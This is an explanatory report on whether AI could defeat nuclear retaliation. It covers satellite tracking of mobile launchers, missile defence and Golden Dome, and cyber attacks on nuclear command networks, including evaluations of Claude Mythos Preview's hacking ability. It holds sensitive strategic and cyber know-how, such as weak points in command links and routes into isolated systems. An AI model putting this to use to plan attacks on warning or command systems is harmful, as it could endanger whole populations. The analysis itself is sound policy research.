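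An attacker would need far fewer warheads if it could redirect them in flight. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 2.7 kilometres in four minutes, so a single 100-kiloton warhead would be enough if it received the launcher's correct position four minutes before impact and could still steer. Fetter and Sankaran explain that American nuclear missiles cannot do this. Their warheads cannot manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight, and the United States has avoided equipping the missiles to receive updates because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. An attacker would therefore have to develop and deploy new missiles as well as satellites. Manoeuvring warheads are less of an obstacle, since the United States developed them in the 1970s.

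### Modelling the seeker and the hider

As with submarines, an attacker has to follow the whole force for days or weeks, because it cannot count on seeing every launcher when it decides to strike. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unsigned research proposal, describes the attacker's knowledge as a probability distribution over every place a launcher might be. A search changes these probabilities even if it finds nothing. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be on any of ten stretches of road, and a satellite searches five of them with an 80 percent chance of detecting the launcher if it is on one of those five. If the satellite finds nothing, the probability that the launcher is there falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent for each searched stretch and rises to about 17 percent for each unsearched one.

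The attacker becomes less certain of a launcher's location each time it could have moved unseen. Crews can work out when satellites will pass, so they can hide during each pass and drive only in the gaps. According to the proposal, even gaps of tens of minutes would defeat the tracking, because a launcher could travel tens of kilometres in each one.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, uses linked models to estimate how large a radar system would have to be to track mobile launchers. One model runs many randomly varied simulations of satellite constellations to estimate how often they detect launchers. Another represents the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position. A third plans the attack by covering the possible positions with warhead blast areas. MacDonald applied the models to attacks on an equal power and a weaker one, using real nuclear forces as a guide.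 Tracking the launchers took at least 50 radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) concluded that satellite tracking was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles, because the countermeasures were cheap or already available. He argued that earlier studies had assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in operation would make the launchers survivable today. That conclusion depends on crews keeping to the satellite timetable for as long as a crisis lasts, and on the defender knowing about all the sensors, including any drones or hidden ground sensors, which would not appear in the timetable.

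The Stanton proposal includes jammers and simple physical decoys among its countermeasures. If the defender defeated the attacker's radar, the attacker would have no way to watch large areas at night or through cloud. A jammer gives away that someone is hiding something nearby, but the defender can also put jammers where there are no launchers.

### What cheaper satellites change

Radar satellites have become much cheaper since the American government last seriously considered building a constellation to track launchers. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study whose most capable option, a constellation of 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites,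 at about $1 billion for each additional one. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5–10 million each.

But each ICEYE satellite covers much less ground. The rate at which a radar can search for moving vehicles is proportional to its transmitting power multiplied by its antenna area. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that, by this measure, an ICEYE satellite has about a hundredth of the capacity of a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching one of those would take about 100 small satellites costing $0.5–1 billion in total, which saves little or nothing per square kilometre searched. The main advantage is that 100 satellites pass overhead much more often than one.

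If MacDonald's 50 satellites had roughly the capacity of those in the 2007 study, replacing them would take about 5,000 small ones, costing $25–50 billion. Launching them at the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for a Falcon Heavy rocket would add less than $1 billion. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping the system going for 20 years would cost $100–200 billion, not far below MacDonald's figure. A small antenna would also make it harder to distinguish a slow truck from the ground around it.

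Mass production could lower the price much further. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each, although they are three times as heavy as ICEYE's. It had about 5,800 working in April 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) puts the constellation at more than 10,000. Industry could therefore readily build 5,000 radar satellites, though these need much more power than communication satellites. At $1 million each, they would cost $5 billion. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and production to bring similar price reductions, and thinks that satellites and image analysis could then locate most dispersed launchers. He concedes that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

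### North Korea, Iran and larger countries

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are more optimistic about finding mobile launchers. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce", they note that the United States and its allies had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. But they argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster data processing, have since made hiding much harder. In the article, they map how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch and conclude that the country's launchers are highly vulnerable.

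Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, was impressed by Lieber and Press's analysis but pointed to a footnote in which they grant that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area and Russia about 140 times. A satellite passes over a point in Siberia at least as often as over one in North Korea, but it can image only a limited area per pass, and in a large country it has to divide that capacity among many more roads.

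A country's size also determines whether aircraft can help. North Korea is narrow and lies between two seas, so radar aircraft and drones outside its airspace can see much of it. They can't see far enough to cover the interior of China or Russia, and flying inside would mean violating the airspace in peacetime or facing strong air defences in war. The Russian International Affairs Council says that Russian forests hinder detection even from space, and that mobile missiles were meant to force an attacker to use far more warheads.

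Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran is the best recent evidence of what a modern hunt for mobile launchers can achieve. According to CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the later ones. But Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling in drones, and CSIS doubts that the United States could count on control of the air over China. By Israel's figures, about 240 launchers survived. That result was good enough in a conventional war, where Israel could keep hunting between waves, but any launcher that survived a disarming nuclear strike could fire at a city.

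### Deception and the limits of computation

A state hiding its launchers can use AI too. Edward Geist's "fog of war machine" would have ample material on land, where ordinary vehicles and radio signals surround the real targets. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that making a launcher look like a common vehicle can work better than building realistic dummies. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile carried in a truck that looked identical from outside to a common type of semi-trailer. Hundreds of thousands of these semi-trailers were on Soviet roads, and nobody could have picked out the missile truck from even the sharpest satellite images. A defender could also use generative AI to produce false radio traffic, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

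The attacker has to train its software mainly on what the defender does in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran note that a defender may hold back some of its disguises during exercises, so the attacker could not be confident that its software would work in a war. The defender would also be uncertain, because it cannot test its disguises against the attacker's secret software. Researchers have printed patterns that make image-recognition programs miss a car seen from above, but a pattern that defeats one program may fail against another, and these patterns do not hide a vehicle from radar.

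A disguise also has to work against every sensor at once. A launcher that looks like an ordinary truck on camera may still be detected by its weight, its heat, an escort or a radio call. Each additional sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, and an informer in the missile unit can identify the launcher however well it is disguised.

Geist also argues that some tracking problems may be computationally intractable. To track trucks over time, software has to match each truck in one image to the same truck in the next. Ten identical trucks can be matched in about 3.6 million ways across two images and about 13 trillion ways across three. Software can find the best match between two images quickly. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast as the number of trucks grows. Most computer scientists believe that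 no such method exists, and if they are right, superhuman AI could not find one.

But a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be manageable in most real cases. A truck cannot jump 50 kilometres in a minute, so frequent observations rule out nearly all of the possible matches. The attacker also doesn't need the single best match. If it can narrow the candidates for a launcher to three trucks, it can strike all three. Deception is a more serious obstacle when it removes the information needed to tell trucks apart. If two identical trucks enter a tunnel and leave an hour later, no amount of computing can establish from outside which one carries the missile.

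A realistic trial could test Geist's view that AI favours deception on land. One part of an armed force would hide its launchers for several weeks, free to use decoys, jammers, tunnels and civilian trucks, while another part tried to track them. At a moment neither side had chosen, the trackers would have to give the position of every launcher. If they repeatedly succeeded, and if each additional convincing decoy cost more to deploy than to identify, the case for Geist's view would be much weaker.

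## Intercepting the missiles that survive a first strike

A disarming strike that missed a few launchers could still succeed if the attacker shot down the missiles they fired. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, 40 in Alaska and 4 in California. Such interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55 percent. If China fired all 620 warheads in its stockpile and used no decoys, the interceptors would stop about 24 of them, or 4 percent. But when CSIS applied a model of an American first strike to the 2030s, China was left with fewer than 30 working warheads. Against 30 warheads, again without decoys, the same interceptors would stop about 20, or two-thirds.

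Chinese planners have reason to count American interceptors as part of a first-strike force. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korea, describes American plans for 60 warships that could carry a newer interceptor, the SM-3 IIA. Together with the original 44, these interceptors would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, warned that China would respond by greatly expanding its arsenal, and China has since built hundreds of silos. A defence can provoke this response long before it works well, because planners who must guarantee retaliation can't assume that the interceptors will fail.

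Interceptors around silos or command posts make a state's retaliation more secure. They are useful even if many warheads get through, whereas a defence of cities has to stop nearly every warhead.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal interception

A defence can try to hit a missile in three phases of its flight.

| Phase | Time available | What the defence must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
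| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Detect the exhaust and hit the missile before it releases its warheads | Interceptors must already be close |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Pick out the warhead from everything around it | Light decoys follow the same path |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Under a minute | Hit a very fast warhead near its target | Each battery protects a small area |

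During the boost phase, a missile's exhaust is bright and its warheads and decoys are still on board. But an interceptor fired from land, sea or air must typically launch within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, less than a minute after sensors confirm the missile's launch. China's and Russia's main missile fields are too far inland for that, so only interceptors in orbit could reach missiles rising from them. Even a hit may leave the warhead intact, in which case it would fall short of its target, perhaps on Canada or another part of the United States.

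The midcourse phase allows more time, but space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic travels alongside a warhead hundreds of times heavier. The side firing the missile can release many such balloons and hide the warhead inside one. The interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into the target. Its infrared sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

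Ground radars can watch for longer, but the retaliating state could blind many of them with a nuclear explosion in space. The American Physical Society estimates that a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across. The American system's tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind this region. Radars using higher frequencies might still track the objects for part of their flight, but would be less able to tell them apart.

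Air drag separates the decoys from the warheads when they reenter the atmosphere. Drag slows an object in proportion to its area divided by its mass, so a balloon the size of a warhead but a thousandth of its weight slows a thousand times as fast. This happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Interceptors that rely on it must be based very close to the target, so a country would need separate batteries for every city it wanted to protect.

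Success against shorter-range missiles is weak evidence of success at this task. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half failed on their own. Israel and its partners intercepted an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. That was a good result against conventional warheads, but around ten missiles still hit their targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's record is not evidence that a national American shield would work. Intercontinental warheads travel at more than 7 kilometres a second, over twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired. Israel's lower-tier interceptors also work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

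### How many warheads get through

Firing several interceptors at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success and they fail independently, four interceptors will all miss about 4 percent of the time (0.45⁴) and stop the warhead about 96 percent of the time. Forty-four interceptors can cover 11 warheads this way, with a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11, but none would be left for a twelfth.

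Defences can also work in layers, and the fractions that get past each layer multiply, like the parts of a first strike. If *N* warheads face two independent layers that stop fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that none gets through is

[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)]^*N*.

If 100 warheads face two layers of defence that each stop 90 percent of the warheads reaching them, one warhead gets through on average, and the chance of stopping all 100 is about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the defence would have to stop each warhead with a probability of 99.9 percent. Against ten surviving warheads, the same two 90 percent layers would have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

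These figures assume that failures are independent, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. If there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools both layers completely, the average number of leaks rises from 1 to about 11, because all 100 warheads arrive in one war out of ten. Similarly, if a fault common to every interceptor caused 10 of the American system's 45 percentage points of failure, four shots would stop a warhead 88 percent of the time instead of 96, and no number of additional shots could raise that above 90 percent.

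The American system was built in a way that could have given its interceptors many shared flaws. The physicist Laura Grego examined its construction before she co-chaired the American Physical Society study, which draws on that work. To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Missile Defense Agency cut the engineering short and used designs that often existed only as prototypes. It installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an interception test.

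The 55 percent figure is uncertain. Twenty tests are consistent with a true success rate from about 32 to 77 percent, which would give four shots between a 79 and a more than 99 percent chance of at least one hit. The tests were also easier than intercepting missiles in a war would be. Only two used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental missiles, and in every successful test the testers had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. If a missile released one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons, firing four shots at each object would use up all 44 interceptors.

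The study concludes that the capabilities of American defences are low and will probably remain so for 15 years. It considers only attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles without multiple or manoeuvring warheads. Russian or Chinese missiles would be harder to stop than these. However, the study does not consider what would happen if AI greatly accelerated weapons research.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

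An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth continuously and spends most of its time far from any particular missile field. It can help only if it is close enough to reach a missile before the engines stop. The Foreign Policy Research Institute used a 1990 model to estimate how many interceptors a constellation would need. The model amounts to

*n* = *m* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²,

where *m* is the number of missiles fired together, *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the highest latitude covered, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *r* is the radius of the missile field and *t* is the time between the interceptor's departure and the end of the missile's burn.

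China's densest silo field has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometres. The institute assumes that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. An orbiting interceptor that sets off 45 seconds after a launch has 145 seconds to reach the missile before it stops burning, and at 4 kilometres a second it can cover 580 kilometres. About one interceptor in 300 would be close enough at any moment, so assigning one to each of 110 missiles would take about 33,000 in orbit, more than three times the number of Starlink satellites.

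The result depends heavily on the time available. The first row of this table comes from the institute's estimates, and the second applies the same formula to a faster-burning missile.

| Missile's burn time | Interceptor leaves after 45 seconds | Interceptor leaves after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 33,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 seconds | 201,000 | 91,000 |

The retaliating state chooses how long its missiles burn. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that designing a solid-fuelled missile to burn out in 100 seconds would make it only 5 percent heavier. Replacing existing missiles would take years, but a state designing a new one could include the shorter burn time from the start.

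Slower missiles are easier to intercept. The institute estimates that a constellation of about 2,600 interceptors could assign one to each of 34 heavy Russian missiles, if the interceptors left after 30 seconds. However, that estimate allows interception up to 100 seconds after a missile's engines stop, by which time it might have released most of its warheads. All these constellations provide only one shot per missile, and a second shot would require twice as many interceptors.

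A first strike would make interception easier by leaving fewer missiles to fire together. Mobile launchers carry one missile each and would probably be scattered. A surviving submarine is more dangerous because it can fire many missiles from one place.

### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build such a constellation as part of Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend against every kind of missile attack, including attacks from Russia and China. The PBS report *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) says Trump initially put the cost at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later put it at $185 billion over ten years.

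In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had kept its design secret, so CBO based the estimate on an illustrative design of its own. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten missiles at once from space. A single surviving submarine could carry more than ten missiles. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports that the orbital layer accounts for about $730 billion, and that Guetlein has conceded it may be too costly to build.

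The Pentagon's immediate plans are more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against smaller states and against surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, is meant to add newer technologies such as lasers. Protecting leaders would make American retaliation more secure, but a rival could not be sure the system would stay that limited.

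Twelve companies had passed ground tests for orbital interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds in the next round, and another $40 million to the first. To improve its sensors, it has also ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for Golden Dome from two companies, for $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026).

A lack of funding may delay or end the effort. Trump asked Congress for an extra $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the money was unlikely to come. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head warned the effort would probably end without additional funding.

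### What an added missile costs each side

A rival can respond to a defence by building more missiles, so the cost-exchange ratio is a basic test of whether the defence can keep up. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional intercontinental missile costs about $20 million and that the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much on orbital interceptors to match it. Even if that multiple were ten times too high, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

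The table compares that cost estimate with lower ones. The middle two rows use the Chinese silo field described above, with interceptors that launch after 45 seconds. The last row assumes the missiles burn for only 100 seconds. The lowest interceptor price comes from Pimpale, who expects AI to cut costs sharply.

| Case | Interceptors per added missile | Cost of each in orbit | Defence spending per dollar of missile |
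|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, liquid-fuelled missile | 550 | $18–33 million | $500–900 |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute price | 300 | $4.3 million | about $65 |
| Pimpale price | 300 | $0.2 million | $3 |
| Pimpale price, 100-second burn | 1,830 | $0.2 million | $18 |

On these figures, adding missiles is always cheaper than adding interceptors, though at Pimpale's price a much richer state could afford to keep up. But the ratios assume that every added missile survives to be fired. If a first strike destroys 90 percent of them, the rival has to build ten missiles, for $200 million, to have one more survive. At Pimpale's price, the attacker would spend $60 million on interceptors, plus the cost of striking the ten new missiles, and would still spend less than the rival. At the Foreign Policy Research Institute's price, the interceptors would cost $1.3 billion, far more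 than the rival's missiles. If the missiles burned faster, the attacker would spend more than the rival even at Pimpale's price, since stopping the one survivor would cost $366 million.

Adding warheads to existing missiles is usually cheaper than building new ones, and it works against midcourse defences, where every warhead and every convincing decoy is another target. It does not help against an interceptor that destroys the whole missile during its boost phase. A rival could also give each warhead its own small rocket, so that the warheads separate as soon as the main engines stop, an arrangement Russia tested in 2017. Or the rival could bypass the defence with weapons such as cruise missiles or nuclear torpedoes.

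### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors might cost only about $20 billion. Launching each one-tonne interceptor would cost $100,000, assuming reusable rockets cut the price to $100 per kilogram. Building it would cost another $100,000, assuming AI does most of the design work and factories mass-produce the interceptors.

If the interceptors were spread evenly around the Earth, about 200 could reach a missile that burned for 190 seconds, provided they left 45 seconds after its launch. A submarine that fired 16 missiles almost at once would face about 13 interceptors per missile. With a 100-second burn, only about 30 would be within reach, or fewer than two per missile. Pimpale assumes that submarines fire about one missile a minute, which would give other interceptors time to move into range. But in 1991 the Soviet submarine *Novomoskovsk* launched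 16 missiles in under four minutes.

The price is much more doubtful. Building an interceptor for $100,000 would mean spending less than half what SpaceX spends to make a Starlink satellite, which has no kill vehicle. The kill vehicles on some existing American interceptors cost about $60 million each in today's money, although the United States has made few of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute uses $1.3 million per interceptor and calls that the extreme low end of any estimate. At that figure, plus current commercial launch prices, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $430 billion.

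Pimpale also leaves out the cost of replacing satellites, which last about five years in such low orbits. Replacing a fifth of them every year would add $4 billion a year at Pimpale's price, or about $86 billion at the institute's. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford the constellation even if the true price were five times Pimpale's. If the true price were twenty times Pimpale's, replacements would cost $80 billion a year, nearly a tenth of the defence budget.

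A rival could also attack the interceptors. A 1990 study by an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cited by the institute, found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbital interceptors at about one-fortieth of the cost. Very cheap interceptors would weaken that advantage, since few rockets cost less than $200,000. But the rival would only have to clear a gap over its launch site for a few minutes. A nuclear explosion in orbit would be even more effective, because roughly a tenth of the constellation would be in its line of sight and the radiation it left behind could damage many of the others later.

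Pimpale replies that after a first strike, a rival would have few anti-satellite weapons left and would struggle to coordinate them. That is plausible for the hours after an attack, but the rival could act before it, while the interceptors are being built. Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years and grants that nobody could hide it. The rival could use that time to shoot down the first interceptors, put its own weapons in orbit or build faster-burning missiles.

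### What better AI could change

AI could help most by telling warheads from decoys. Software could combine readings from many radars and infrared sensors and look for small differences in how objects cool, spin or wobble. Suppose 10 warheads arrive among 100 decoys, and the software rejects 90 percent of the decoys but also 5 percent of the warheads. The defence would then fire at about 20 objects instead of 110, but it would miss an average of one warhead every two attacks. A stricter filter would save more interceptors but miss more warheads.

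As with disguised launchers, the rival can keep its best decoys hidden until a war. If the warhead is inside one of many identical balloons, passive sensors may not collect enough information for any software to tell which balloon holds it. The defence could learn more by acting on the objects, and Pimpale favours doing this with lasers that vaporize a little of each object's surface. This would push an empty balloon off course but barely move one containing a warhead. The lasers would need to hit many objects quickly and accurately from a great distance.

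AI could also shorten the time between detecting a launch and releasing an interceptor. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would shrink the constellation needed for the Chinese silo field by about 30 percent. But clouds can hide a solid-fuelled missile for its first 30 seconds, so this would take better sensors as well as faster software. People would have no time to check the decision to fire, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. A rival could exploit this to use up interceptors by launching cheap rockets that looked like missiles.

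Better design also has limits, because a faster interceptor reaches more of the sky but needs disproportionately more fuel. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates, raising the speed from 4 to 8 kilometres a second cuts the number of interceptors needed to about a quarter but makes each satellite more than seven times as heavy, so the total weight in orbit roughly doubles. AI might find lighter electronics and better fuels, but interceptors would still have to carry fuel.

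AI could make the largest difference by lowering production costs, but this is also Pimpale's main uncertainty, because much manufacturing skill exists only in the habits of experienced workers and factories take time to build. Pimpale thinks the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million, with each carrying tens of kill vehicles. Suppose the United States bought 300 interceptors, each with 20 kill vehicles that had a 55 percent chance of hitting. Against 320 warheads without decoys, it would have nearly 19 shots per warhead, and almost no warheads would get through unless the kill vehicles shared a flaw. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the same force would have fewer than two shots per object, and about 88 warheads would get through.

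## Cyber attack on warning and command systems

If a missile crew never receives a valid order to fire, the attacker has no missile to intercept. Hackers might be able to block that order without destroying anything, and AI models have recently become much better at the kind of hacking this requires. How much this threatens retaliation depends on how a nuclear order travels and how many routes it can take.

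### From warning to launch

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command and control than Russia or China does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Maintaining and modernizing them from 2025 to 2034 would cost an estimated $154 billion. A retaliatory order passes through six steps.

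| Step | What happens | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see the heat of a missile's exhaust within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile | Two kinds of sensor |
| Assessment | Software combines the data, and officers confer on whether the attack is real | Human judgment and alternate command centres |
| Decision | The president consults advisers and chooses a response | Several places to command from, including aircraft |
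| Authentication | The president gives a code from a card, and crews check the order against sealed codes | Crews already hold the codes they need |
| Transmission | A short encrypted message goes to silos, submarines and bombers | Several radio and satellite links at once |
| Execution | Crews check the message and launch | At least two people must act, and aircraft can launch the silo missiles if ground centres fail |

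Hays (2026) estimates in *On the Precipice* that an intercontinental attack might give only 15 to 30 minutes' warning. The United States seeks confirmation of an attack from two sensors that work on different physical principles. In November 1979, a training tape made a Soviet missile attack appear on American warning screens. Officers held a first conference to assess the threat, but the sensors themselves showed no attack, so they did not go on to the next conference, which would have prepared a response.

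The order to fire goes out by several routes at once. Satellites and ordinary radio carry it to the silos and bombers. E-6B aircraft send it to submerged submarines at very low frequencies, using long wire antennas trailed behind them. The same aircraft can launch the silo missiles.

Many core parts of the system still run on old or analogue equipment, which gives hackers less to attack. Hays warns that the danger is greater where these parts connect to newer digital ones. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes links ranging from simple phone lines to highly classified networks, some of them on commercial infrastructure, and notes that the replacements rely more on internet-like networks. Old and new equipment will have to work together for years, because the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038 and the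 Air Force does not expect its new airborne command centre before the mid-2030s.

Outsiders know much less about which Russian and Chinese links are digital, so estimates of how far a hacker could get into them are largely guesswork. Fetter and Sankaran think it plausible that both countries' weapons have flaws like those found in American ones. China usually stores its warheads apart from its missiles, so people must receive an order to move and fit the warheads before anyone can fire. This gives an attacker more messages to block, although China might have days to send them, by courier if necessary.

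### Delayed warnings, doubtful warnings and blocked orders

A cyber operation could aim to delay a warning, make leaders doubt it, or stop their orders from arriving. Duplication protects orders much better than it protects warnings, because an order needs only one working link, whereas leaders may require two kinds of sensor to confirm a warning. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating each sensor or communication link independently, it has a 75 percent chance of preventing that confirmation but only a 6 percent chance of blocking an order sent over four links.

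But the links may not be independent. If there were a 20 percent chance that a single flaw in shared equipment would disable all four, the attacker's chance of blocking the order would rise to 25 percent. Many critical American sites are also clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so a physical attack could damage several at once.

Cortino and Murphy describe the rule that governs the whole system as "always/never," meaning that a weapon must always fire when the president orders it and must never fire otherwise. Every lock that guards against an unauthorized launch can also fail and block a genuine order. An attacker that wants to prevent retaliation therefore has an easier task than one that wants to start a war, because it only has to make a genuine order unreadable, not forge one.

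Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that could have let outsiders send forged launch orders to American missile submarines. The Pentagon has since found serious cyber vulnerabilities in newer weapons, including the next American missile submarine and the next silo-based missile.

In conventional war, hackers have helped aircraft get past air defences. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American operation in the 1990s that fed false information into Serbia's air defence network through its telephone system. In 2007 Israel reportedly cut the link between Syrian radars and their operators' screens while its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor. Both targets were much weaker than a major nuclear power, and both attackers needed the attack to work only briefly. In 2011 American planners considered a similar attack on Libya's air defences but used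 conventional weapons instead.

### What a few minutes are worth

A short delay in warning could leave a country too little time to launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit. Suppose missiles launched from another continent take 30 minutes to arrive. If satellites report them after 2 minutes, leaders take the 15 minutes that Pimpale thinks they need, and sending the order and launching take another 5, the victim has 8 minutes to spare. A cyber attack that delayed the warning by 10 minutes would make the launch too late. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about 14 minutes, so the victim would be too late even without a cyber attack.

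Bombers and mobile launchers also need warning time to get away from their bases. To survive a 100-kiloton warhead aimed at its garrison, a launcher would have to be about 2.9 kilometres away, which takes a little over four minutes at 40 kilometres an hour. If its crew lost five minutes' warning, the launcher could be destroyed at its garrison.

Delaying a launch order would do little to protect the attacker from submarines at sea, which could still destroy its cities a day later. The attacker would have to block every communication link to the submarines for weeks while it hunted for them, and the victim would be working to restore those links. If the victim had a 10 percent chance each day of restoring a link, it would have a 96 percent chance of doing so within a month. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2019) lists lasting control of surviving forces as one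 of the American system's four functions, so the system's designers have long assumed that presidents might need to send orders well after the first explosions. A state can also arrange in advance for retaliation without new orders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

A physical attack could make the blackout last longer. Missiles could destroy the fixed command centres and transmitters while hackers tried to disable the aircraft and satellites meant to replace them. American planners in the Cold War expected the Soviet Union to attack communications with both nuclear weapons and jamming. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the purpose would have been to make the American response ragged and weaker. A ragged response would also be easier to intercept.

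### What AI models can do

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic's greatest concern was that the model could also do this and combine the resulting exploits into complete attacks.

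*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which the model had to take over a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment, but later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

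Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit software flaws. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. Epoch found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than in a typical period of 2025. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in model usage to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if anyone had spent as much. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

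These results are already out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the AI Security Institute thought AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is modestly better at such tasks.

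### Isolated military networks

The institute's tests gave Mythos Preview access to a simulated network from the start, which skipped the hardest part of an attack on a nuclear command network. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

A success rate of 3 in 10 is also much less useful in a nuclear attack than in crime. A criminal can attack a thousand companies and profit from the 300 successful intrusions, but a state trying to prevent retaliation has to defeat several networks at the same moment, on the first attempt. With a 30 percent chance against each of five independent networks, it would defeat all five about 0.2 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance against each, it would succeed 59 percent of the time, and with a 99 percent chance,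 95 percent of the time. Better AI could therefore make a large difference, but only once it had become very reliable.

Isolating a system from outside networks helps the defender but does not guarantee safety. In 2010 the Stuxnet attack reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. An isolated system still needs spare parts, software updates and people to maintain it, and each gives an intruder a possible way in. AI can help plan such an intrusion, but a spy may still have to recruit a technician or tamper with a shipment.

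Nuclear software is secret, so a model cannot search it for flaws the way it can search public code such as curl. But secrecy also means that few outsiders have looked for those flaws. If a rival stole a copy, a capable model might find in days what the system's own engineers had missed for decades. The attacker would still need access to the working equipment to exploit a flaw, and some analogue equipment provides no such access.

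### Keeping a hidden way in

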